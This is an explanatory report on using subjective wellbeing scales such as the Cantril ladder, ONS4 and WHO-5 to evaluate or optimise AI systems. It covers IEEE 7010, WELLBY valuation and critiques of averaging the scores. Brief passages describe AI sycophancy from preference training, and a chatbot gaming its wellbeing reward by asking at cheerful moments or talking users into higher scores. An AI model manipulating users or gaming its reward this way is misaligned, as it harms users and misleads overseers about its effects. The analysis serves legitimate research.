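# Subjective wellbeing scales as measures and objectives for AI systems: validity and comparability

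## The scales, and what it means to judge an AI system by them

Subjective wellbeing is people's own report of how they evaluate and experience their lives. Researchers measure it with short survey questions, most of which ask for a number between 0 and 10. Official measurement in Britain goes back to 1991, according to the UK government's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal supplementary Green Book guidance*. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich economies, reports in its *Guidelines on Measuring Subjective Well-being* (2025) that by 2023 close to 90% of its member countries collected data on life satisfaction in nationally representative surveys.

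Some engineers, standards bodies and companies now propose to judge AI systems by the same questions. They reason that if a chatbot or a recommender (the software that picks the next video or post) is any good, the people who use it should end up saying that their lives are going better. People disagree about how far to take this. Some would make the score the system's objective, the quantity that the system, or the team running it, is rewarded for raising. Others doubt that answers from different people can be averaged at all, and others would collect and monitor the scores but never let a system optimize for them.

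### What the questions ask

The OECD divides subjective wellbeing into life evaluation, a person's overall judgement of their life; affect, their feelings and moods over a short period; and eudaimonia, their sense that their life has meaning and that what they do is worthwhile. The Cantril ladder, the ONS4 and WHO-5 are among the most widely used scales, and they cover these three components unevenly.

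| Scale | What it asks | Period | Answers | Component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cantril ladder | Which step you stand on, between the worst and best possible life for you | Now | 0 to 10 | Life evaluation |
| ONS4, satisfaction | How satisfied you are with your life | "Nowadays" | 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely) | Life evaluation |
| ONS4, worthwhile | How far the things you do in life feel worthwhile | None given | 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely) | Sense of worth |
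| ONS4, happiness | How happy you felt | Yesterday | 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely) | Affect |
| ONS4, anxiety | How anxious you felt | Yesterday | 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely), high is bad | Affect |
| WHO-5 | How often five statements about mood, energy, rest and interest were true | Past two weeks | 0 (at no time) to 5 (all of the time) for each statement | Affect, mostly |

The American psychologist Hadley Cantril developed the ladder around 1960. The interviewer describes a ladder with steps numbered from 0 to 10, explains that the top is the best possible life for you and the bottom the worst, and asks where you stand at the moment. Your score is the step you choose, and a country's score is the average step. The words "for you" let each person define their own top and bottom, which is why Cantril called the method self-anchoring. The question never uses the word "satisfied",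 though people often describe it as a satisfaction question. Someone who can picture a much better life might say 5 and still be fairly content.

The ONS4 come from the Office for National Statistics (ONS), Britain's statistics agency. The satisfaction question is close to the one the OECD recommends above all others, which asks about "life as a whole these days". In its notes for interviewers, the OECD explains that "these days" is meant to prompt a considered judgement rather than the mood of the moment. It also warns translators that the worthwhile question is about whether a person's activities have meaning or purpose, and should never seem to ask whether life is worth living. One Nature Institute's *Assessment of Well-being indicators for Well-being Framework* classifies the worthwhile question under satisfaction with life, while the OECD treats it as a separate component.

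The answers to the two questions about yesterday are meaningful only across a large group, because any one person's yesterday may have been unusual (a funeral, a birthday). The OECD considers its own set of "yesterday" questions unsuitable for surveys of fewer than 2,000 people and ideally wants 5,000, so a company testing a product with 300 users is well short of the minimum.

A high score on the anxiety question is bad, while a high score on the other three is good. The ONS reports the four answers separately, so this doesn't affect its own figures, but anyone who combines them into one number must first reverse the anxiety score by subtracting it from 10. Suppose a user answers 7 on each of the first three questions and 3 on anxiety. The reversed anxiety score is 7, so the average is 7. A month later, the user's anxiety has risen to 6 and the other answers are the same. The correct average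 falls to 6.25. If an engineer forgets to reverse the anxiety score, the average instead rises from 6 to 6.75, and a system trained to increase that average would be rewarded when users become more anxious.

WHO-5, from the World Health Organization, asks about the past two weeks. Respondents say how often they felt cheerful, calm and active, how often they woke up rested, and how often their days held things that interested them. The five answers add up to a raw total between 0 and 25, which is multiplied by 4 to give a score out of 100. Answers of 3, 3, 2, 4 and 3 make 15, so the score is 60. The multiplication adds no precision, since the scale still has only 26 possible values. Changing one answer by one step moves the score by 4 points, while a common rule of thumb treats a change of 10 points as meaningful. All five statements are positive, so a higher score is always better and no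 answers need reversing. WHO-5 has no question about life as a whole or about worth, although the statement about interesting days comes close to asking about worth.

### Monitoring, evaluating and rewarding

"Judging an AI system by wellbeing" can mean at least three things, and much of the argument over the scales depends on which one people mean.

Monitoring means following a whole population's scores over time, as when a national statistics office reports each quarter how satisfied people are. It doesn't require explaining what caused a rise or a fall. Monitoring is the best established use of the scales. OECD figures show that 20 of the 27 national wellbeing initiatives in its member countries include subjective measures. Even so, the data can be unreliable. The ONS has published personal wellbeing figures since 2011, but in October 2024, after problems with response rates and weighting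 in the underlying survey, it paused its estimates for individual local authorities and kept only the quarterly figures for the UK, its countries and its regions.

Evaluation tests whether a particular system made a difference after its release. An employer might give half its staff an AI assistant for their email, ask everybody the WHO-5 questions beforehand and again two months later, and compare the two halves. The half without the assistant is needed to identify the cause, since a rise in scores could otherwise come from the assistant or from the change of season.

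Rewarding a system for the score goes a step further. A video app might put the satisfaction question to a sample of its users every week, train a model to predict each answer from what the user had watched, and then rank videos for everyone by the predicted answer. The system would shift towards whatever goes with higher scores many times a day, without anyone reading the results and deciding what to do about them. The OECD lists monitoring, early warning of later problems such as poor health, and the design and evaluation of policy as common uses of these data. Some governments let the scores influence their budgets, which brings the scores closer to being a target, but none of the uses the OECD lists resembles the video app's.

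The effect of a faulty score also depends on how the score is used. In monitoring, it misleads readers, but they can also look at income or health figures. In an evaluation, it may lead a company to keep a product it should have dropped. When the score is the reward, the system can exploit the fault, as with the anxiety question above.

### When a score is good enough

Whether a scale suits a given use depends on four properties. Reliability means that people whose lives have not changed give much the same answer when asked again. Validity means that the answer tracks what the scale is supposed to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too heavy is reliable but not valid. Comparability means that the same number stands for the same level of wellbeing regardless of who gives it, when they give it or how the question was delivered. Sensitivity means that the scale registers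 real changes. A scale can do well on some of these properties and badly on others, and they are not equally important for the three uses.

A small piece of algebra makes the last two easier to talk about. Suppose each person has some underlying state of wellbeing, W, that nobody else can see, and that they turn it into an answer, R, by a rule:

R = a + bW

Economists call this rule the reporting function. The shift, a, is how high or low a person's answers generally are. The stretch, b, is how much of the scale they use. With a large b, small changes in life produce big changes in the answer. This simple version leaves out the random noise in real answers, which makes them less reliable.

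Suppose Ana and Ben are both at W = 6. Ana reports her state as it is (a = 0, b = 1) and answers 6. Ben keeps to the upper middle of the scale (a = 3, b = 0.5) and also answers 6. An app then raises both of them to W = 8. Ana now answers 8 and Ben answers 7, so the app appears to have helped Ana twice as much. A third person, Chloe, also starts at W = 6 but has a = 2 and b = 1. Her first answer is 8, so she looks happier than Ana and Ben did at the start, though all three were at the same W.

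Comparing a person with themselves removes part of the problem. Subtract the earlier answer from the later one and a disappears:

R₂ − R₁ = b(W₂ − W₁)

The shift no longer matters, but the stretch does, which is why Ben's gain still looks half the size of Ana's. This also assumes that a and b stay the same between the two surveys, and they may not. Say Ana's answer goes from 6 to 8 after the app arrives and is back at 6 a year later. Two different changes could produce that same 6. Her W may really have gone back to 6, which researchers call adaptation. Or her W may still be 8 and she has become harder to impress, so that her a has dropped from 0 to −2, which is called rescaling.

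The linear formula also fails at the ends of the scale. If Chloe's W rises to 9, the formula gives 11, but the form only goes up to 10. She ticks 10, and will still tick 10 however much higher W rises.

### Wellbeing indicators in IEEE's work on AI

The most developed attempt to bring such measures into AI comes from IEEE, a professional association of engineers that also writes technical standards. In 2019 it published *Ethically Aligned Design*, a set of recommendations on AI and ethics with a chapter on wellbeing. Its companion, *The State of Well-being Metrics (An Introduction)*, lists the Cantril ladder among the more commonly used measures and describes the four ONS questions, but does not include WHO-5 among the psychological scales it highlights. It also credits the first edition of the OECD guidelines, from 2013, with "definitively settling" whether happiness can be measured. The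 Ana and Ben problem shows that this claim is too strong, at least for comparisons between people.

The formal standard followed a year later. IEEE (2020) lists 7010-2020, the *Recommended Practice for Assessing the Impact of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems on Human Well-Being*, as an active standard that draws on existing wellbeing indices. As a recommended practice, it advises organisations but, unlike a full standard, sets no requirements. Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues (2020), who helped write it, describe the process in *IEEE 7010*. An organisation first sets out what its system does and whom it may affect, and talks to those people in interviews or focus groups. It then picks indicators from twelve domains, recording the source of each and the reason for choosing it. Next it collects baseline data from users and from a statistically similar population, and continues collecting data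 after release. It looks for changes, uses the findings to improve the system, and repeats the process.

On paper, this is a fairly careful form of evaluation. Comparing users with a similar population is a weaker check than assigning people to the system at random, because people who choose to use a product may differ from those who don't in ways that no statistic captures. Schiff and colleagues accept that it is hard to attribute a change to one product, but argue that this is a reason to refine the method rather than abandon it. The standard also sensibly lets organisations adapt an indicator that does not suit their product. However, the OECD wants its questions asked in their exact wording, and a company that rewrites one can no longer be sure that its users' average measures the same thing as the national figure.

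Schiff and colleagues name neither the ladder nor WHO-5 in their account of the standard, and they mention the ONS measures only as an example of how countries track wellbeing. They describe it as asking an organisation to choose well-tested indicators, without specifying which. Its domains include affect, psychological wellbeing and satisfaction with life, so each of the three scales would fit, but the other domains range from education and work to government and the environment. IEEE's endorsement of the ladder and the ONS4 comes from *Ethically Aligned Design*'s companion list. *What are you optimizing for?* (2021), a paper on recommender systems, adds that wellbeing assessments in general mix reports of how people feel with reports of what they did and with statistics such as the unemployment rate.

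Some of the people behind the standard want to go beyond evaluation. In *A New Paradigm for Autonomous and Intelligent Systems Development*, written while the standard was still in draft, Schiff, Murahwi and colleagues (2019) called for wellbeing to be a key performance indicator for AI, though they thought life satisfaction and affect were too narrow to use alone. Musikanski (2020), who chaired the working group, argues more bluntly in *A Short Review of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE)* that a manufacturer's wish to avoid harm counts for nothing while its product optimises for sales and profit, and that data scientists and engineers should settle for nothing less than optimising for wellbeing itself.

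## The case for using wellbeing scores as the objective

If engineers are to optimise for wellbeing itself, as Musikanski demands, they must decide whose idea of wellbeing to use. Economists who study life satisfaction have an answer, though they developed it for government spending rather than for chatbots.

### People as judges of their own lives

Supporters of wellbeing scores argue that each person should judge how well their own life is going. The usual alternative is a list of indicators. Stray (2020), in *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being*, gives the example of the OECD's Better Life Index, which includes rooms per person, years in education, air pollution and voter turnout. Anyone who wants a single score from such a list must decide how many rooms make up for a lost year of schooling, and it isn't clear who would be an expert on that. Someone who answers a life satisfaction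 question weighs these things for themselves. If friends matter more to them than money, a lonely year will lower their answer more than a pay cut. Frijters and Krekel (2025), in *WELLBY*, describe their measure as wellbeing "as judged by individuals themselves". The Happier Lives Institute, which compares charities by how much wellbeing they produce, also puts letting people speak for themselves near the top of its reasons for using the measure in *What is a WELLBY?*

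Wellbeing scores rely on people to judge how their life is going, but not to identify the causes. Analysts estimate how a new park or a lost job affects satisfaction by statistically comparing the scores of people who have and haven't experienced it. The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), its manual for weighing up spending proposals, contrasts this with surveys that ask people what they would pay for something. Such surveys rely on people predicting how they will feel, and HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) reports that people often predict badly. Even the jobs people take and the neighbourhoods they move to don't always show what makes them happier.

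Anglian Water, an English utility, estimated the monetary value of flooding's harm in two ways. First, its researchers matched flooding records to answers in a national survey and estimated that sewage flooding inside a home lowered life satisfaction by about half a point for six months. At the Treasury's conversion rate, this was equivalent to £145,220 per property. When the company instead asked customers about flood risks in a hypothetical scenario, the estimate was £101,500. HM Treasury suggests that part of the gap arises because the first method measured the effects of floods that had happened, while the second asked customers about a risk.

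Defenders also argue that wellbeing scores treat people more equally. Rich people can pay more for the same improvement, so methods that rely on willingness to pay tend to give them more weight. The Treasury assigns the same monetary value to a point of life satisfaction whatever a person earns.

### One number for every part of life

A general-purpose chatbot can affect a person's rent dispute, coursework and relationship with their sister in the same week. Measuring these effects separately would require an indicator for each and a way to combine them. A life satisfaction score should reflect any effect large enough to change how the person sees their life, including effects that nobody thought to measure.

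Unemployment is the standard example of a harm that income doesn't fully measure. HM Treasury cites a British estimate that being out of work lowers life satisfaction by 0.46 points, after allowing for income and health. An indicator based on income would miss this entire loss.

A single number also makes it possible to compare very different things. The Happier Lives Institute found that psychotherapy in low-income countries produced about five times as much wellbeing per dollar as cash transfers. The 27 charity programmes in its chart range from 0.02 to 105 point-years of life satisfaction per $1,000 donated, where a point-year is a one-point gain lasting one year. Differences in how people use the scale would have to be very large to reverse the order of the top and bottom programmes, but small differences could reorder programmes with similar scores.

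### What clicks and approval reward

Defenders need only show that a wellbeing score, even an imperfect one, is a better objective than what companies optimise now. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the limits of a common method for training chatbots, in which raters pick which of two replies they prefer and training makes replies like it more likely. This works when raters can see at once whether a reply succeeds, as with code that runs. It works less well when somebody asks whether to leave their partner, because the preferred reply may simply be the one that agrees with them. The result is sycophancy, which Anderson and colleagues define as unjustified agreement or endorsement. Companies that charge by usage or try to retain users also encourage sycophancy.

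The consequences of bad advice, such as regret or a broken friendship, may appear weeks later, and companies seldom measure them. When an outcome arrives long after many small actions, it is hard to tell which action caused it, which machine learning researchers call the credit-assignment problem. Training therefore tends to rely on whatever signal is plentiful. A YouTube executive once argued that viewers are by definition happier watching seven minutes of a ten-minute video than all of a one-minute one. YouTube later added viewer satisfaction surveys to its ranking.

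A system may learn more from clicks than from life satisfaction answers, even though clicks are a much worse measure of how well someone's life is going. This weakens the case for using wellbeing scores as the objective. Millions of clicks arrive every day, and each is tied to a particular video or reply. Life satisfaction answers arrive rarely and also reflect everything else that happened to the person.

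Anderson and colleagues want companies to offer at least one widely available, opt-in mode that is optimised and evaluated for long-term wellbeing. Users would decide whether the assistant acts as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with them or a coach that challenges them. The assistant would have to justify any pushback, and the user could overrule it. The measures would include delayed ones, such as regret, clarity and progress towards goals. They think existing psychological questionnaires can capture several of these well enough to make them useful targets. However, they don't single out life satisfaction, so they support changing the objective without committing to a life satisfaction score.

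*Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) describes engagement and revenue as misspecified objectives, and says AI makes the resulting errors larger because it pursues these objectives at scale. *A framework for designing AI systems that support community wellbeing* argues that every ethical AI system should have improving human wellbeing as an implicit objective. Researchers at large AI companies have also taken an interest. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), a paper about AI for human flourishing, has co-authors at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

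### The WELLBY

The most developed version of the case uses a unit called the WELLBY, or wellbeing-adjusted life year, which is one point of life satisfaction on a 0 to 10 scale for one person for one year. Two people who each gain half a point for a year make one WELLBY, and so does one person who gains a quarter of a point for four years. The WELLBY is modeled on the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which Britain's health service uses to decide whether treatments are worth their price. A QALY covers health problems such as pain and lost mobility, while a WELLBY covers anything that affects how people rate their life satisfaction.

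The best-known defenders of using wellbeing scores as an objective are economists in Britain. Paul Frijters and Christian Krekel set out the method in a handbook for policymakers, and the Treasury built their recommendations into its guidance, according to LSE's *Placing wellbeing at the centre of government decision making*. Richard Layard, also of the LSE, urged readers to use the handbook's tools in his 2020 foreword. Jan-Emmanuel De Neve of Oxford was the lead author of a paper on wellbeing years (WELLBYs) in the *British Medical Journal*, which the Treasury drew on, according to the Wellbeing Research Centre's *Green Book Supplementary Guidance* (2021). Krekel and Frijters (2024), in *The WELLBY*, say the unit can steer decisions towards the activities that produce the most wellbeing for the money, which is close to an objective in the engineer's sense. Frijters and Krekel's 2025 account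 offers the WELLBY to businesses as well as governments.

In its 2021 guidance, the Treasury valued one WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. It used a different method to estimate each end of the range.

The low figure starts from the value the government already gave a QALY, £70,158. People with no health problems report a life satisfaction of about 8, and the Treasury assumed that a life as bad as death would score 1. A year in full health is then worth 8 − 1 = 7 points, so:

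£70,158 ÷ 7 ≈ £10,000

The choice of 1 was a judgement. A small British study had put that point at about 2, and using that figure would raise the result to roughly £11,700.

The high figure comes from income. The Treasury used an estimate that life satisfaction rises by 1.96 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of income, which means each time income multiplies by about 2.7. For somebody earning M pounds, one more pound adds 1.96/M points, so a whole point costs M/1.96. At average earnings of £30,673:

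£30,673 ÷ 1.96 ≈ £15,600

The Treasury rounded this to £16,000 and took the midpoint of the two. The price has since risen with inflation and economic growth, to £15,920 in 2024 prices according to a briefing on children's wellbeing from the CEP, a research centre at the LSE. The 2026 *Green Book* defines the WELLBY in its main text but leaves the value to the 2021 guidance. When an MP asked in June whether that guidance would be updated, Rachel Reeves, the Chancellor, said the new edition reaffirmed the importance of wellbeing but gave no plans for an update (Hansard, *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance*, 2026).

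Only life satisfaction can be converted into money in this way. The Treasury recommends no standard method for putting a monetary value on changes in mood or in the sense that life is worthwhile, so the other three ONS4 questions and WHO-5 have no agreed value.

### A worked example

Imagine a public chatbot that helps people with debts, benefits and housing problems. It costs £8 million and will have 200,000 users. In a trial, the department gives access to a random half of the volunteers, and their life satisfaction averages 0.05 points higher than the other half's. The gap lasts six months. If the whole group of users gains as much as the volunteers did:

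0.05 points × 0.5 years × 200,000 people = 5,000 WELLBYs

5,000 × £13,000 = £65 million

At the Treasury's range of values, the chatbot's benefits are worth £50 million to £80 million, so it looks like good value even at the low end. But it costs £1,600 per WELLBY, compared with £1,000 for a hypothetical twelve-week group support programme that HM Treasury uses as an illustration. If the department could fund only one, it should choose the group programme, provided it could find enough participants.

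The chatbot would cover its costs with a far smaller effect. It needs about 615 WELLBYs, or an average gain of 0.006 points for six months. That is the same as one user in 160 gaining one point while the others do not change.

Now suppose the department is choosing between two versions of the chatbot. One soothes people and raises life satisfaction by 0.08 points for a month. The other nags them to ring a debt adviser and raises it by 0.04 points for a year. The soothing version produces about 1,300 WELLBYs and the nagging version 8,000, though ratings at the end of each chat might well have favoured the soothing one. If the system made such comparisons itself, across thousands of small variations, and kept whatever scored best, WELLBYs would be its objective in the full sense.

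HM Treasury tells British officials to use an established valuation method if there is one, then market prices, then evidence from people's choices. They should turn to life satisfaction after those, or sooner where people tend to misjudge what is good for them. The *Green Book* also says that no single summary figure is enough to judge value for money. The Treasury's guidance is therefore a good precedent for using WELLBYs in an evaluation, but a much weaker one for making them an algorithm's objective.

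### Stray's proposal for commercial AI

In 2020, Jonathan Stray proposed a four-step process for companies to do something closer to that. He then worked at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together technology companies and other groups.

The first is to identify the community that the system affects and involve it. Stray argues that optimising for wellbeing is an attempt to benefit particular people, so they should have a say in it. The community may include people who never use the product, such as drivers stuck in traffic that a ride-hailing app has caused. He admits that nobody knows how to ask a billion users what to optimise for.

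The second step is to choose a metric, preferably an existing one, since good wellbeing measures take years to develop. *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*, a shorter version for the Partnership on AI, adds that the company will usually need a proxy too. The proxy only has to cover the people the system affects, but the company must be able to estimate it for an output that nobody has seen yet. A news feed, for example, has to score a post before showing it, when the post's effect on the reader's life can't yet be measured.

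In the third step, the company can use the metric as a managerial objective, by which it judges a product team, or as an algorithmic objective, which is part of the function that the software maximises. Facebook did both in 2018, when it made survey-based "meaningful social interactions" a goal for its product teams and for its ranking. Stray sees an advantage in the managerial objective, because a team can do things that a ranking algorithm can't, such as replacing personalised ranking with a chronological list.

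The last step is to evaluate and adapt. People have an incentive to game any measure that becomes a target, so a metric may be useful only for a limited time. The community's needs can also change. If a hospital closes, access to emergency care may become more important than what the company was tracking.

Stray makes this case cautiously. He recommends the life satisfaction question because it performs similarly across cultures and tracks how people make major decisions. Kaiser and Oswald likewise find that reported feelings predict later behaviour. But Stray wants other indicators used alongside the life satisfaction question, and writes that optimising only for survey answers "is likely to fail in predictable ways". His main argument is that large systems already optimise for something, and that keeping the current metrics is also a choice with consequences. That is a good reason to look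 for a better metric, but it doesn't show that the metric should be life satisfaction.

### What the case assumes

The calculation for the public chatbot works only if five things are true. HM Treasury states the first two as assumptions behind studies of this kind.

- Answers are comparable between people. Adding up the gains of 200,000 users treats one person's point as equal to anybody else's, so Ben would contribute half as many WELLBYs as Ana for the same improvement.
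- The steps on the scale are equal. Moving from 3 to 4 has to be worth as much as moving from 7 to 8, or the average gain says little without knowing where people started.
- The numbers keep their meaning over time. A comparison group doesn't fix rescaling that the chatbot itself causes, because the group's members haven't used it.
- The effect is large enough to detect. The chatbot pays for itself at 0.006 points, and HM Treasury warns that small changes are unlikely to show up in life satisfaction at all.
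- People report honestly. HM Treasury treats strategic answers as a risk in surveys whose purpose is obvious, and suggests life satisfaction data as a way round it. That protection weakens once users know that their answers steer the product. A chatbot rewarded for high scores could also learn to ask at a cheerful moment, or to talk people into a better number.

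## The case that the scores cannot be averaged or compared

WELLBY calculations assume that the steps on the scale are equal. Some economists argue that this assumption is unjustified and that without it a group's average score has no fixed meaning. A separate objection is that people who have learned to expect little may report being content with a hard life.

### An order without distances

Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang, the best-known critics of averaging, point out in *The sad truth about happiness scales* (2019) that happiness answers come in ordered steps. Somebody who answers "very happy" is presumably happier than somebody who answers "pretty happy", but the answers don't show by how much. A researcher who scores the three usual answers 0, 1 and 2 assumes that the two gaps are equal. Scoring them 0, 1 and 1.5 keeps everybody in the same order and fits the data just as well.

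The choice of numbers for the answers can change which group looks happier. Suppose everyone in group X answers 1, while 40% of group Y answer 0 and 60% answer 2. X averages 1 and Y averages 1.2, so Y looks happier. If the top answer is scored 1.5 instead of 2, Y's average drops to 0.9 and X looks happier, though nobody has changed their answer.

To see when this can happen, call the gap between the bottom and middle answers d₁ and the gap between the middle and top answers d₂. A group's average is the bottom score, plus d₁ times the share of people who answer at least 1, plus d₂ times the share who answer 2. All of X and 60% of Y answer at least 1. None of X and 60% of Y answer 2. So:

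Y's average − X's average = −0.4d₁ + 0.6d₂

Y leads only if d₂ is more than two-thirds of d₁, so the ranking depends on how much going from fairly happy to very happy matters compared with getting out of unhappiness. People could reasonably disagree about that.

No rescoring that keeps the answers in order can reverse the ranking of two groups' averages if one group is ahead or level at every cut on the scale, meaning that at least as large a share of it answers at or above each point. Statisticians call this condition first-order stochastic dominance. Suppose that on a 0 to 2 scale, 80% of one group answer at least 1 and 40% answer 2, against 70% and 30% in another. If d₁ and d₂ are the gaps between successive answers, the first group's average is higher by 0.1d₁ + 0.1d₂, which is positive whatever the size of the gaps. A 0 to 10 scale has ten cuts, and the happier group has to be ahead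 or level at all of them.

### Why Bond and Lang want a stricter test

Bond and Lang think that comparing the shares at each cut is still too lenient, because each answer covers a range of feelings. Bond said in a Purdue University news release (2019) that "very happy" is a broad category and that these studies can't measure differences in intensity within it. Without assumptions about how people are spread within each answer, a ranking on a three-point scale is secure only if nobody in the happier group gives the bottom answer, nobody in the other group gives the top one, and the happier group's share of top answers at least matches the other's share of middle answers. In their empirical appendix, Bond and Lang (2018) retested nine well-known findings and never found data that met these conditions.

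Researchers usually get round this by assuming that happiness follows a bell curve in each group. An example from an earlier draft, Bond and Lang (2016), illustrates the trouble with that:

| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy | Estimated average | Estimated spread (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Group B | 19% | 53% | 28% | 0.60 | 0.68 |

Group B is ahead at both cuts, so no rescoring of the three answers can put A in front. But B's happiness is also more spread out, and the two bell curves cross. Below roughly the 13th percentile, the unhappiest people in B are worse off than the unhappiest in A. Now stretch the lower end of the scale, so that differences among miserable people count for more than differences among happy ones. Bond and Lang do this by replacing each person's happiness H with −e^(−cH), where a larger c means more stretching.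 This keeps everybody in the same order. The two groups tie when:

c = 2 × (0.60 − 0.50) ÷ (0.68² − 0.59²) ≈ 1.75

Beyond that, A is the happier group. Bond and Lang consider values of c up to 2 plausible, since happiness would then be no more skewed than income is. Two bell curves with different spreads always cross somewhere, so some c will reverse the ranking unless the spreads are exactly equal, which real estimates almost never are.

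Ghana ranked among the five happiest of 57 countries when Bond and Lang assumed a bell curve, first when they stretched the top of the scale, and 55th when they stretched the bottom. Other findings were harder to reverse. Only an implausible amount of stretching could overturn the finding that married Americans are happier than those who never married. The result of Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that helped families leave poor neighbourhoods, also held up as long as they ruled out stretching the top. Bond and Lang find stretching the bottom more believable, and suggest that economists might one day agree that unhappiness varies more than happiness does, which would settle some rankings but not all.

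Their criticism would apply even if surveys measured happiness perfectly. It concerns what an average means, and a better questionnaire wouldn't fix it.

### How uneven the steps seem to be

A ranking that could reverse in principle may still hold in practice if only a very uneven scale would reverse it. To test this, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, reran the analyses in 73 papers from leading economics journals, which gave them 28,522 estimates of how things like income, marriage or a policy reform relate to wellbeing. For each estimate, they looked for the least uneven scale that would reverse its sign.

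Their measure of unevenness, C, is the standard deviation of the gaps between neighbouring points, divided by the largest value it could take. C is 0 when all the gaps are equal and 1 when a single gap takes up the whole scale. In the example of X and Y, the groups tie when the lower gap is 60% of the scale and the upper gap is 40%. The standard deviation of those gaps is 0.1 and the maximum is 0.5, so C is 0.2.

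To find realistic values of C, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) asked 1,127 people in Britain and the United States to answer a life satisfaction question and then drag sliders to show how far apart the points had seemed. The average C was about 0.17, and almost nobody went above 0.5. Around 36% said they had meant the steps to be equal. The result in the X and Y example would therefore reverse on a scale only slightly more uneven than the average person's.

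With any spacing allowed, about 60% of the published estimates could change sign. With C limited to the average range of 0.15 to 0.20, about 25% could. In the 2025 version, which used a limit of 0.15, the figure was about 20%. Most of the estimates that flipped were already weak. Among the main results that were statistically significant at the 5% level, almost none reversed under a realistic spacing. Estimates from natural experiments and randomised trials were also less likely to reverse than ordinary correlations, which is reassuring for evaluations that give a chatbot to a random half of volunteers.

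This is a strong reply to the claim that happiness research can't establish anything, but it gives less support to estimates of how large effects are. The 2025 version looked at nine studies that covered both income and unemployment. If the steps between points on the scale are equal, losing a job mattered about 2.4 times as much as a one-unit change in the logarithm of income. If the steps are uneven to a realistic degree, the average ratio could be anywhere from about zero to 10. The Treasury's upper value for a WELLBY is based on the estimated effect of income, so it also depends on the assumption of equal steps.

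There are also reasons to treat the realistic range with some care. The slider task requires people to judge how they themselves use a scale, which is hard. Kaiser and Lepinteur checked the range in other ways, for instance by comparing how tall people rate themselves from 0 to 10 with their actual height, and got values between about 0.12 and 0.24. But the height test works only if people use a feelings scale the way they use a height scale. The methods in the 2025 version also gave conflicting results about which steps are wider. *Evidence Against the Simple Validity of Life Satisfaction Scales* (Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues, 2024) used long interviews to examine the assumption of equal steps, among others, and the title indicates that the evidence went against it.

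Another reply is to compare medians, since the person in the middle of a group stays in the middle however anyone spaces the points. Y's median is 2 and X's is 1, so Y has the higher median under every scoring. However, the median doesn't reflect the 40% of Y at the bottom. On a 0 to 10 scale it also usually moves in whole points, which is too coarse for an app whose average effect might be 0.05.

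### Response times

The economists Shuo Liu and Nick Netzer looked to response times for evidence of how strongly people who give the same answer feel. People answer faster when the choice is easy, so someone who is delighted with life will click "happy" sooner than someone who is only just happy.

Liu and Netzer (2023), in *Happy Times*, surveyed about 8,000 people online and timed every answer. To allow for slow readers, they took the log of each time and subtracted the log of the time the same person took to give their marital status. Each question had a follow-up in which, for example, people who had answered "rather happy" chose between "very" and "moderately" happy. In all 28 comparisons, those who chose the more extreme follow-up answer had answered the first question faster on average, and 25 of the differences were significant at the 1% level.

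When a question had two possible answers, response times were often sufficient to confirm a ranking of groups without assuming that wellbeing follows a bell curve. Married people were more satisfied with their work than unmarried people at every response speed. People on middle incomes were happier overall than people on low incomes, but the method could not confirm that people on high incomes were happier than those on middle incomes.

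With three answers to choose from, the method failed for every question and every pair of groups. A quick "neither happy nor unhappy" doesn't show whether the person was closer to happy or to unhappy, because the middle answer has a boundary on each side. The Cantril ladder has nine such answers, as does each ONS4 question. The follow-up questions might have helped, but how fast people answered them did not track how strongly they felt. Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024) have since worked out more generally, in *Time is Knowledge*, what response times can reveal about a hidden variable.

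The approach suits software because a company could record response times at almost no cost. But the company would have to replace the established scales with a yes-or-no question, and could then no longer compare its results with national figures. The main version of the method also assumes that everybody draws the line between "happy" and "unhappy" in the same place, so it doesn't correct for differences in how people use the scale.

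### People who expect little

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985) that a person who is badly fed, overworked and ill can still be cheerful if they have learned to want only what seems possible. Being at peace with a bad situation is different from judging it to be good. An average of happiness answers misses this difference, most of all for the people who have been poor or mistreated the longest.

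Sen pointed out in the *BMJ* in 2002 that Kerala had the longest life expectancy of any Indian state and also the highest rate of self-reported illness. Bihar, where lives were much shorter and medical care far worse, had the lowest rate. People with more schooling and better access to doctors are more likely to notice that something is wrong with them and expect it to be treated. The example shows how far self-reports can mislead, but it concerns illness and doesn't prove that reports of life satisfaction mislead as badly.

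In a British survey with a seven-point life satisfaction question, Bond and Lang found that disabled people seemed to give one of the top answers at a much lower level of satisfaction than others did. The result depends on assuming that the underlying feelings follow a particular family of distributions. If it is right, average scores understate how much worse off disabled people are, and a system that made their lives easier would have less room to raise their answers.

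Low expectations don't cancel out hardship altogether. Unemployed people in Britain are still less satisfied with their lives, and the poorest group in Liu and Netzer's survey was the least happy. But Sen's objection requires only a partial effect. If hardship makes people's lives worse and also lowers their standards, their scores will fall by less than they should. Equal spacing between the points on the scale would not fix this, because the problem is what people compare their lives with.

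Sen proposed looking instead at capabilities, meaning what a person is able to do and be, such as being well nourished or taking part in public life. This approach again requires deciding how much each capability should count.

### Ranking lives by preference

The French economist Marc Fleurbaey tries to respect people's own priorities without relying on how satisfied they feel. This is closer to how economists have usually worked. According to the Happier Lives Institute, economists came to define utility by preferences and mostly gave up on measuring or comparing feelings.

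In *Beyond GDP* (2013), Fleurbaey and Didier Blanchet discuss a method that converts a whole life into an equivalent income. Suppose Dana earns £25,000 and has constant back pain. She would find it just as good to earn £18,000 in full health, so her equivalent income is £18,000. Eli is healthy and earns £20,000, so his is £20,000. On this measure Eli is better off, even if Dana rates her life satisfaction at 8 and Eli rates his at 6. If they have the same priorities and would both choose Eli's life, Fleurbaey thinks it would be odd to call Dana the luckier one because she is easier to please.

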